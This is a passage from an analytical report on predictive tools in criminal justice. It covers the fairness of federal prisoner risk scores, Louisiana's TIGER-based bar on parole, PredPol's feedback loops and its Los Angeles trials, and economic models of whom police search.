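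Anyone choosing a penalty therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more, and PATTERN's two scales for men show an easy case and a hard one. The general scale overstates the risk of Black men relative to white men. Correcting this would lower Black men's scores and their false positive rate, so both tests of fairness favour the same change until the scale is calibrated. The violent scale understates Black men's relative risk. At the same score, they were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men to be arrested for violence. A calibration penalty would raise their scores relative to white men's, whereas a penalty for unequal false positives would lower them, because Black men's false positive rate is already 47 per cent, against 29 per cent for white men.

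The institute's reviews give priority to calibration, as does most current work. A warden who reads a score needs it to mean the same thing for every prisoner. Equal false positive rates matter more to a prisoner who would stay out of trouble and wants the same chance of going home early as anyone else in that position. Finocchiaro (2024) gives a technical reason for caution about penalising a gap in false positive rates, which is that it changes the quantity the model learns to estimate, while a calibration penalty need not. The forecasts of 0.4999 in the Georgia contest are an extreme case, since they no longer estimated a person's risk.

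Calibration also depends on which outcome the tool predicts. PATTERN predicts arrests, so even a perfectly calibrated version would reproduce any racial bias in policing. The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on new convictions, which might reduce this problem. According to GAO, it is too early to tell whether the Department of Justice will be able to use the data.

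As of January 2026 the bureau was still using PATTERN 1.3, and the latest published revalidation was from August 2024. Officials told GAO that they had not found an ideal solution to the racial differences. The department's duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending it. The U.S. Supreme Court may give prisoners another way to challenge how the bureau applies the law. On 2 November 2026 it heard *Maxwell v. Dinis*, which will decide whether federal prisoners can ask a court to review the wrongful denial of credits they have earned (Newland, 2026, *Justices Must Untangle Habeas Issues In First Step Act Case*).

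## Louisiana's parole law and a risk score built for another purpose

A parole system that counts only new crimes by the people it releases does best by releasing nobody. In the earlier example of 1,000 prisoners, 26.5 per cent would offend if the board released everyone. If the board holds the group with a 60 per cent risk, the rate among those released falls to 18 per cent. It falls to 11 per cent if the board also holds the 30 per cent group, and to 5 per cent if it frees only the safest 200. The number of new offenders also falls at each step, so by either measure the board always does better by releasing fewer people.

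Since August 2024, Louisiana's parole board has been able to release only prisoners whom a computer program rates as low-risk. The program's creators meant it to identify the prisoners who most needed treatment.

### A score for choosing whom to treat

Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed the program, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), with a $1.75 million federal grant. ProPublica's investigation with Verite News traces it to a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create TIGER, told reporters that the prisons were supposed to flood the highest-risk people with services such as addiction counselling, therapy and job training. In a related project, the Bureau of Justice Assistance (2017) paid to test the tool while providing services to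 1,000 people at moderate to high risk.

TIGER's developers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021). The university put TIGER's accuracy at 80 per cent or more, compared with 62 per cent for the 13-question tool it replaced. These figures do not show how many of the errors were false positives.

The parole board began using the scores in 2018, and at first they helped people get out. The older tool had rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium-risk, while TIGER rated most as low-risk. Theortric Givens left prison after 44 years partly because of his low score.

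A cut-off for offering treatment can be low, as in Philadelphia, but a cut-off for barring parole should be higher, because a false alarm can keep someone in prison for years longer. The 2024 law set no new cut-off. It requires a "low-risk level designation" from any validated tool that the head of the corrections department approves, and doesn't define "low". Under the older tool, the same requirement would have barred most prisoners from parole.

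### From one factor to a bar

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) requires every prisoner seeking parole to have both a low-risk rating and a unanimous vote from a three-member panel. Previously, two votes were enough if the prisoner met several conditions, including a low-risk rating, and a prisoner without that rating could still be paroled by a unanimous vote. The law also raised the required time without a serious disciplinary offence from one year to three. A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place after 1 August 2024, so these conditions apply to people already in prison for earlier crimes.

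About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high risk rating, though not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole.

The score is based mostly on a prisoner's past, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations. It includes nothing he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. Under the Louisiana Administrative Code (2024), the assessment has both fixed and changeable components, but the changeable ones may serve mainly to identify which programmes a prisoner needs. Other tools give credit for conduct in prison. The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles uses a risk score with items that can change during a sentence, and PATTERN, the federal tool, lowers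 a prisoner's risk score for completing courses.

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. The parole board was due to hear his case in September 2024, but two months beforehand prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Decades earlier he had violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and past violations weigh heavily in the score. His sentence had about five more years to run.

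Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record when he came before the board in 2021. The warden praised his work on his addiction and said he had kept taking classes even when they could no longer shorten his sentence. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole. One success doesn't show that the board should release everyone with a moderate rating, but his case shows that a hearing can give the board useful information beyond the score.

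### How much the score explains

The board paroled 185 people in 2024 and 2025, compared with 858 in the two years before, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years*. Hearings fell by 60 per cent, from 1,785 to 714, though the board's own reports put the later figure at 734. The share that ended in parole fell from 48 to 26 per cent. The score can explain only the fall in hearings, because it determines who gets one. By itself, it should have raised the share granted parole, since the people who still get a hearing have the lowest predicted risk.

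Other causes reduced the number of hearings too. The board held none until 20 March 2024, while its new members were in training, according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Laws passed between 2017 and 2020 had made many more prisoners eligible, but the board had already heard many of their cases.

Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score. At that pace, the score would have prevented about 270 hearings by the end of 2025, a quarter of the total fall in hearings. This rough estimate may be too low because it is based only on hearings the board had already scheduled.

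The timing also suggests that the score was not the main cause of the drop. The state paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month once the law took effect in August 2024. But the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 71 parole grants in 2024. If about 30 of those came after 1 August, about 40 came in the roughly four months between the first hearings and the new law, or about nine a month. On that estimate, most of the drop happened before the score became a bar to parole.

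By then the board had changed. Governor Jeff Landry, who took office in January 2024, had appointed five new members to its seven seats. Two of them voted for parole in only about 21 per cent of cases, while the chair, whom Landry's predecessor had appointed, did so nearly twice as often. These differences matter more under the unanimity rule, because one member can now block any release.

In August 2025, four of five parole board members voted to release Ray Soileau, who was serving 14 years for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother, who has one leg and needed his help, had asked the board to release him, and an assistant police chief supported her. He was denied parole because the vote had to be unanimous. The old law would also have required a unanimous vote, because he had assaulted officers, but it would have let him apply again after two years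 instead of the five he must now wait.

### The case for the law and its cost

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, said that hopeless applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. But the number of cases the board heard fell by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023, which does not support his claim. Landry argued that early release insults victims and returns violent criminals to the streets. The board points out that its cases have become harder, since people convicted of violent crimes made up about 43 per cent of prisoners in 2012 and more than 55 per cent in 2025. That is a fair reason to expect more refusals, but it does not justify cancelling the hearing of a man serving time for drugs.

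Critics of the law note that 22.2 per cent of parolees returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3 per cent of people released at the end of their sentences. The board cites a similar gap as evidence that its reviews work. But a board that releases mostly low-risk people will produce such a gap even if parole has no effect on reoffending. The gap also widens as the board becomes stricter, just as the reoffending rate fell in the example of 1,000 prisoners.

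A legislature might reasonably want people to serve their full sentences as punishment, whatever their risk, but a risk score is a poor tool for that because the people who committed the worst crimes are often among the least likely to reoffend. Nordyke said none of the second-degree murderers in the 15 years of data had returned to prison. The bar can therefore deny a repeat drug offender a hearing, while a murderer rated low-risk may still get one.

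Landry's 2026 budget proposed $798 million for prisons, which ProPublica calculates is 9 per cent more than the state spent in the 2024 fiscal year, after inflation. It included 688 more beds at the state's largest prison. The number of state prisoners rose by roughly 2,200, or about 8 per cent, in his first two years. The drop of 673 in paroles explains less than a third of that increase at most, and the risk score caused only part of the drop. A separate law that limits time off for good behaviour will probably add more prisoners in the long run. The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation in Boston, predicts that the law will double the prison population by 2034.

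The bar delays many releases but does not prevent them. Under the older rules, many prisoners with a moderate or high rating still go home early for good behaviour, and the law gives the board no say. In 2025 the board began reviewing these prisoners' records to decide whether they need special conditions of supervision. This review is close to TIGER's original purpose, but it happens at the end of the sentence, when little time is left for treatment in prison.

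No court appears to have ruled on the low-risk requirement as of December 2026. Several scholars, including Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, think the requirement may violate the US Constitution, which forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. The chance of parole has traditionally counted as part of a sentence, and people like Alexander lost it because of a score they cannot improve.

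### What prisoners do when parole is out of reach

The economist Ilyana Kuziemko (2012), in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, worked out when a prison system should let someone go. Let C be the cost to society of holding a person for another month, and r(t) the harm he could be expected to do in that month if he were free after serving t months. The total cost is lowest if he leaves when

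r(t) = C.

This is the threshold K/H from the start of the report, applied month by month. It gives each person a release date because risk tends to fall with time. Kuziemko estimated that in Georgia each extra month in prison cut the chance of returning within three years by 1.3 percentage points. Suppose prison is worth its cost only while the risk is above 30 per cent. At that pace, someone who starts at 43 per cent should leave after 10 months, and someone who starts at 56 per cent after 20. A score based on a prisoner's past mostly measures the starting risk, so it misses much of the decline.

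Kuziemko also found that Georgia's parole board knew things a formula would miss. In 1981, to free prison beds quickly, the state released several hundred non-violent prisoners before the dates the board had set. This let her compare people who had served the same time but whom the board had planned to hold for different periods. Each extra month the board had planned was associated with a rise of about 3.6 percentage points in the chance of returning to prison. Adjusting for age, criminal record, offence and similar facts weakened this link by less than a quarter. Her sample had only 519 people, none of them violent offenders, so the result may not extend to harder cases.

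Parole can also change how prisoners behave. People convicted in Georgia after 1997 of certain crimes, mostly assault and robbery, had to serve at least 90 per cent of their sentences. Kuziemko compared them with prisoners convicted of other crimes, before and after the change:

| Outcome | Average | Change linked to the 90 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary offences per year | 0.77 | up 0.10 (about 13%) |
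| Prison programmes completed per year | 0.58 | down 0.13 (about 22%) |
| Returned to prison within three years | 21.9% | up 6.5 points (about 30%) |

The misconduct result is statistically significant only when the 2 per cent of prisoners with the most offences are left out, and better record-keeping over the period makes the programme figures less reliable. The reoffending result is the firmest. The rule added only about two months to the average term, and longer terms reduced reoffending in her other estimates, so the likely cause of the rise in reoffending is that prisoners had lost hope of early release. She calculates that applying the rule to every crime would have increased Georgia's prison population by about 10 per cent and also raised crime. A state court struck the rule down in 2006.

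Louisiana's law gives prisoners with a low rating more reason to behave well, because they now need three years with a clean disciplinary record. Those with a moderate or high rating gain nothing from the parole board by taking a course or staying out of trouble, although some can still earn time off for good behaviour. TIGER was meant to steer these prisoners into courses. Alexander told reporters that prisoners had lost hope of shortening their sentences and had turned to drugs and violence. His account fits the Georgia results, but the effects of Louisiana's law will take years to measure.

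### Should anyone decide by predicting individuals?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to this whole type of decision, in which machine learning predicts a person's future and the prediction is used to decide about that person. They call this "predictive optimization". They raise seven objections and found at least partial evidence for them in all eight systems they studied. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the people who build and use them can show otherwise.

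Several of the objections fit Louisiana closely. One is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because the decision can change the outcome. Holding a prisoner may lower his risk of reoffending, as time in prison did in Georgia, or raise it by removing his reason to reform. TIGER predicts his risk if he is released now, but not how five more years in prison would change it.

The label is another problem, because LSU measures reoffending by return to prison within five years, and a parolee can be sent back for breaking a parole rule without committing a new crime. The data may also be out of date, since the model was trained on people released years ago and the board stresses how much the prison population has changed. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, more than double their share of the state's population. Black and white people use illegal drugs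 at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it more often, and the score counts drug convictions.

Wang and colleagues also argue that people need a real chance to contest a decision, and that providing one uses up much of the time an automated system was supposed to save. At Allen's hearing, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, Allen said it was, and the board released him. Alexander never got the chance to argue that his score was wrong. Wang and colleagues' warning that people will game a score hardly applies here, because nobody can change his age at first arrest. For the same reason, nobody can improve his rating by reforming.

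Defenders of prediction reply that parole boards also make predictions, and make worse ones. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. The New York parole board hardly sorted prisoners by risk, and Louisiana's board seems inconsistent too, because its members often disagree about whom to release. But Kuziemko's results suggest that boards can predict risk well, so the quality of their predictions seems to vary from state to state.

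Even if the reply is right, it doesn't justify Louisiana's law. In New York, Laqueur and Copus found that a model could help mainly by identifying low-risk people whom the board was refusing. Louisiana's score cannot do this, because a low rating only qualifies a prisoner for a hearing, and a higher rating rules the hearing out. In 2025, the first full year of the bar, the board refused 277 of the 391 prisoners it heard, or 71 per cent, although under the law all of them needed a low-risk rating to be released. If the score is as accurate as LSU reports, the state could use it better by treating a low rating as a strong reason for release and letting the board judge moderate-risk cases, as it did with Allen.

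## Sending patrols where crime is predicted

Police patrols change the data on crime, much as parole decisions leave gaps in the data on reoffending. Officers sent to a street may deter a burglary that would have been recorded, or notice a drug sale that nobody would have reported. For about a decade, the company PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, sold police departments software that selected streets for them to patrol.

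### How the software ranked the map

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe the method. It divides a police district into squares with sides of 150 metres, about the size of a city block, and calculates an expected rate of crime for each one:

λ = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω × e^(−ω × days since that crime).

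The background rate, μ, is high for squares that had a lot of crime over the past year. Each recent crime adds an amount that fades with time, because burglars and car thieves often strike again near the same place. This idea is borrowed from models of earthquake aftershocks. Here θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the speed at which the effect fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 a day, a burglary would raise the expected rate by 0.02 crimes a day at first and by about half that a week later.

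Early each morning the software re-estimated these values from the past 365 days of records and listed the 20 squares with the highest rates. Officers were to spend their free time on shift in those squares.

The software set μ, θ and ω to the values that made the recorded crimes most probable. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the wrong objective, because it rewards accuracy on every square while the police use only the top 20. They suggest maximising the share of crime that falls in the flagged squares. That would still reward predicting recorded crimes, whereas the police want to reduce crime. The formula also has no term for the effect of patrols on crime.

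Records also miss many crimes. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics reported in 2019 that 41 per cent of victims of violent crime had told the police. Other crimes, such as drug possession, have no victim to report them, so they enter the records mainly when an officer comes across them.

### Two districts and a runaway loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn of coloured balls to show what happens when a forecast learns from crimes that patrols find. Each ball is a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit to A turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent, in the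 long run the officer goes only to B.

In a simpler version, a department has 1,000 patrols a round and divides them between the districts in proportion to the crimes its officers found in the previous round.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 5 | 406 | 594 | 41 | 65 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
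| 20 | 141 | 859 | 14 | 95 |
| 40 | 24 | 976 | 2 | 107 |

The patrols in round 2 match the true split of crime, which is 52.4 per cent in B. The department then counts B's extra crime again in every later round, because B gets more patrols and each patrol there also finds more crime. The ratio of B's patrols to A's therefore grows by a tenth each round, even though no officer in the example is prejudiced or makes a mistake.

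How fast this happens depends on how quickly old records drop out. If the urn keeps every ball and starts with ten of each colour, B's share reaches two-thirds only after about 30,000 recorded crimes, which the one officer would need nearly 800 years to record. For districts this similar, an imbalance in the starting records matters more than the runaway feedback. Two districts with identical crime that start with 609 and 379 records would keep a split of about 62 to 38 indefinitely, because nothing in the urn model corrects the starting imbalance.

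Those starting figures come from the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime. Ensign and colleagues simulated them with estimated true rates of 3.69 and 2.82 crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose to 100 per cent.

Residents' reports of crime weaken the loop, because they come in no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula puts the busier Oakland area at about 60 per cent, and district B in the example at 53.6 per cent. These errors are small, but the calculation assumes that residents of every area report crime at the same rate.

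Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a share of each area's discovered crimes equal to its share of patrols. In round 10 of the example, B received 70 per cent of the patrols, so the department drops 70 per cent of the 77 crimes found there and keeps 23. It drops 30 per cent of A's 30 and keeps 21. B's share of the remaining records is then back to about 52 per cent. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data this way before feeding it to PredPol's published algorithm, the forecasts moved around the correct split but remained noisy.

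A department could do this without access to the software's code, but it would need to log its patrols and record which crimes its officers discovered. The method also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. It corrects for the crime that patrols reveal but not for the crime they prevent, so an area that is quiet because of patrols would still look safe.

### Drug crime in Oakland

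The Oakland figures come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared police records with an independent estimate of drug use. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These mostly poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

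Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents with extra patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. In a further simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime in each square they targeted, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted more and more crime in the targeted squares relative to the others.

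PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and people don't always take drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that drug crime was the only kind for which a better measure than police records existed, and that the loop would arise even from representative data. The reply is fair about the mechanism, but the 20 per cent was an assumption, and how much patrols add to the records depends on the crime. Officers can find more drugs by searching more people, but the police usually hear of a burglary from the victim. The Oakland results are therefore a strong warning against forecasting drug arrests, but weaker evidence about PredPol's usual work.

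### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general form. They call a prediction performative when people's decisions based on it influence the outcome. Write D(m) for the data that arise once people act on model m. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed, but here every new model produces new data, on which engineers then train the next one. A model m* is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model back:

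m* = the model with the lowest average loss on D(m*).

Perdomo and colleagues work out when repeated retraining settles at such a point. Roughly, a small change in the model must not change the data too much.

A stable model may still be badly wrong about the world. If every patrol goes to district B, police discover crime only in B, and a forecast that puts all crime there matches the data perfectly. Its loss on new data therefore cannot reveal the mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which means finding patterns in the data, from steering, which means changing the data, and either can make a model look accurate.

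Sending officers to a square where the software predicts a burglary can also deter the burglar. The prediction then looks wrong, although the police got what they wanted. Counting correct predictions therefore favours patrols that uncover crime over patrols that prevent it.

### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues tested the method in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately picked 20 squares per shift, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. The researchers counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles over the 510 days of the trials.

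Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, were co-founders of PredPol, and five of the seven held its stock. (Mohler later co-wrote the critique of the fairness prize in the Georgia contest.)

To measure each map's accuracy without the effect of patrols, they looked at days when officers did not receive that map. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7 per cent of crimes and the analyst's 2.1 per cent, while randomly placed squares would have contained about 1 per cent. In two districts of Kent, England, where officers received neither map, the algorithm's squares contained 9.8 and 6.8 per cent of crimes, and the analyst's 6.8 and 4.0 per cent.

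The algorithm clearly ranked squares better than these analysts did, but much of its advantage may have come from choosing mostly the same squares each day. In Southwest, on average, 97 per cent of its squares were the same the next day and 62 per cent were the same a month later, whereas the analyst kept only 27 per cent overnight and tended to follow the latest crimes. A list of the blocks with the most crime over the past year might have done nearly as well, but the researchers compared the algorithm only with maps of the last three or seven days.

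The evidence that it reduced crime is much weaker. Mohler and colleagues compared the number of crimes in a division each day with the minutes officers spent in the squares. On algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 per cent. On analyst days, the estimated effect was half as large and could have been due to chance.

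Officers visited the squares when they had time, so the patrol minutes were not random. A day with a lot of crime brings more calls and leaves less time for patrols, so crime would be lower on days with more patrolling even if the patrols did nothing. The experiment randomised which of the two maps officers used. The difference between the maps is about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 patrol minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7, so it may well be zero. The raw counts were also similar. Foothill division recorded 346 target crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days, and North Hollywood had 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst.

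The squares held only 4.7 per cent of the crime in Southwest, so even stopping every crime in them would not have produced the 7.4 per cent cut there. Patrols would also have had to deter crime well outside the squares. Earlier experiments have found such effects, but a simpler explanation is that busy days affected both numbers.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), accept that the data are too imprecise to show that crime fell more with the algorithm than with the analysts. But CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of programme evaluations, lists the difference as statistically significant.

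Mohler and colleagues also estimated that a car theft costs $11,398, a burglary $6,676 and a theft from a vehicle $3,812, counting losses to victims, police and court costs, and costs to offenders. If 1,000 minutes of patrol prevented one crime, even a theft from a vehicle would justify the time as long as an hour of patrol cost less than about $230. The calculation leaves out the burden on people who live in the squares, some of whom officers will stop and question without cause.

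### Who was arrested

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trials to test whether the algorithm led to racially biased arrests. By then Brantingham and Mohler were also directors of PredPol. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in a division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days.

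Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's squares as in the analysts' squares, and the algorithm's squares also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar under the two maps in two divisions. In Foothill they were lower with the algorithm, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9 per cent with the analysts' map.

This is good evidence that replacing those analysts with the algorithm did not make arrests much more unequal. It does not show that arrests were fair, because the police already relied on the analysts' maps, and it does not cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The algorithm learned from burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report, so the extra arrests had little chance to affect later forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues warn that results might be worse with data on arrests or on crimes that officers pursue at their discretion.

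The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, found that predictions in 38 places disproportionately covered neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. PredPol had long answered such criticism by pointing out that its algorithm used no data on race. But the records it used reflect where people call the police and where officers already patrol.

### Counting hits in Plainfield

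*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) compared predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Plainfield suited the test because its police had bought the software but, officials said, never used it to direct patrols. The Markup excluded 129 of the 23,760 predictions because officers had happened to pass through the predicted squares. Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 matched a reported crime in type, place and shift, a success rate below half a per cent.

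This figure looks bad in large part because the crimes were rare. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) shows that the software produced 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded 336 crimes of the relevant kinds in 297 days. Even if each crime had matched a different prediction, only about 1.4 per cent of the predictions would have been correct. In the Los Angeles trial, which the researchers counted as a success for the algorithm, about one Southwest square in a hundred contained a crime.

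The software anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 per cent. This is a better guide to accuracy than the share of predictions that came true, but it means little unless we know how many crimes a simple map would have caught with the same number of squares. The Markup judged the predictions slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

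Neither percentage measures crime reduction. A square with a 1 per cent chance of a burglary might be worth a visit if the visit takes little time and deters the burglar. A forecast that predicted half of all crimes would not reduce crime if officers ignored it, as they did in Plainfield, or if burglars moved a street away. Only a comparison with places or days without forecasts can show whether forecasts reduce crime, and Los Angeles compared two maps but had no days without a map.

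### After Geolitica

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on its budget, and two months later Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Elgin and Plainfield also dropped the software. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company that had bought the rival forecasting product HunchLab in 2018, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-planning system. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code.

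The British government is now building a more ambitious system, an interactive map of where crime in England and Wales is most likely. It announced the map in August 2025, in *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, and plans to have it fully working by 2030. The first £4 million was for prototypes by April 2026. According to Government Technology's *Police to use AI crime mapping by 2030*, the map will draw on police, council and social services data, including the behaviour patterns of known offenders. The map would therefore come closer than PredPol did to the predictions about individuals that the European Union restricts.

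The second phase will develop the map at street level and run pilots that aim to cut targeted crime by 30 per cent locally, starting with knife crime, according to Innovate UK's *£50m research and innovation programme launched to make Britain's streets safer* (April 2026). In *Crime mapping in the AI era* (June 2026), Fraser Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the publication of detailed crime data and wrote that the new maps were still in development. PoliceAI, a £75 million national centre that opened the same month, is prioritising the sorting of digital evidence in its first year.

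Police already use a simpler map. The Home Office's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* (April 2026) describes a £26 million fund for the 27 forces whose areas have 90 per cent of the knife crime in England and Wales. National mapping technology marks hotspots as small as 0.1 square kilometres, roughly four PredPol squares, and the forces send them patrols, cameras, facial recognition and metal-detecting arches.

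This could set off a feedback loop, depending on which offences the map counts. The police learn of most stabbings from victims, witnesses or hospitals, wherever the stabbings happen. They find most illegally carried knives by searching people, and a knife arch will find knives wherever the police use the map to place it. If the maps count possession offences, forces could apply the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose, or leave those offences out.

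The same choice affects the 30 per cent target. More searches can raise recorded knife crime while stabbings fall, and a force that stops searching can appear to meet the target. Professional Security's *Crime survey latest* reports that the Office for National Statistics does not generally regard police records as a reliable guide to overall crime trends. Hospital admissions for stab wounds would be a better label for the pilots because they depend much less on where the police patrol.

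## Searching people: finding the most contraband or preventing the most crime

Police can use forecasting software to decide which streets to patrol, but officers still choose whom to stop and search. The hit rate, the share of searches that find something illegal, is one measure of those choices. To get a high hit rate, police should search the people most likely to be carrying drugs or weapons, but to minimize crime, they should search the people most likely to stop carrying them if they expect a search. When these are different people, raising the hit rate can also raise crime.

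### Equal hit rates as a test of bias

State police recorded 1,590 searches of drivers on the I-95 highway in Maryland between January 1995 and January 1999. Black people made up 18 per cent of drivers on the road but 63 per cent of those searched. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) asked whether prejudice explained the gap, or whether officers were only trying to make as many arrests as possible.

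In their model, officers and drivers respond to each other. A driver who carries drugs gains u if nobody searches the car and loses j if somebody does, so carrying pays only while the chance of a search is below

u / (u + j).

If a load of drugs is worth $1,000 to a driver and getting caught costs $19,000, the driver expects to break even when the chance of being searched is 5 per cent. For drivers who would gain $2,000, the break-even chance is about 9.5 per cent, so officers must search them nearly twice as often to discourage them. Officers search whoever they expect to yield the most arrests. If one group carried drugs more often than another, officers would search it more until its members cut back. Eventually every group has the same hit rate (the share of searches that find drugs), although officers may search some groups far more than others.

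Prejudiced officers would keep searching Black drivers even after the hit rate for them, the share of searches that find contraband, had fallen below the rate for white drivers. A lower hit rate for Black drivers would therefore be a sign of prejudice, and researchers can look for it without knowing everything the officers saw. Knowles and colleagues applied this test to data from Maryland and could not reject the hypothesis that officers were simply maximising arrests.

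### Deterring people from carrying

Officers who pass the test may still prevent less crime than they could. *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (Persico, 2002) works out when forcing police to search two groups at more equal rates reduces total crime. People in the model choose between crime and legal work, so the answer depends on the legal earnings open to each group. Extra searches deter more crime in a group if many of its members are already close to choosing legal work.

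The economist Charles Manski's *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence* (2006) considers a planner who wants to minimise the combined cost of crime and searches but knows only roughly how much searches deter people. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt objects generally to prediction in policing, arguing that it can increase crime if the people whom police target respond less to policing than everyone else. In a review of the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that the success rate of searches and the total amount of crime can both rise sharply.

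Suppose 100,000 people drive through a region, 20,000 in Group A and 80,000 in Group B, and the police make 5,000 searches a year. They first search 5 per cent of each group, and at that rate 8 per cent of Group A and 4 per cent of Group B carry contraband. Because Group A has the higher hit rate, the police move 1,000 searches from Group B to Group A, which raises Group A's search rate to 10 per cent and lowers Group B's to 3.75 per cent.

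Suppose also that raising a group's search rate by one percentage point lowers the share who carry contraband by 0.4 points in the more responsive group and 0.1 points in the other.

| | Before the move | After, if Group B responds more | After, if Group A responds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers in Group A | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Carriers in Group B | 3,200 | 3,600 | 3,300 |
| All carriers | 4,800 | 5,100 | 4,500 |
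| Searches that find something | 240 | 285 | 244 |
| Hit rate | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.9% |

The hit rate rises in both cases, but the number of carriers rises in one and falls in the other. The hit rate rises more in the case where crime rises, so a department that judged the move by its hit rate would prefer the outcome with 600 more carriers. One extra search deters 0.4 carriers in the more responsive group and 0.1 in the other, whatever the groups' sizes. The hit rate depends on how many people carry contraband now, so it does not measure how many would stop if searches increased.

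Harcourt measures responsiveness by elasticity, the percentage fall in offending when the search rate rises by 1 per cent. One extra search then deters

elasticity × share who carry / search rate

carriers. A lower elasticity in Group A is not quite enough to make the move backfire. Since Group A starts with twice the share of carriers, its elasticity must be less than half of Group B's. But if police already search Group A so much that both groups carry at the same rate, as they do when the Maryland model settles, a search deters fewer people in Group A even if the elasticities are equal.

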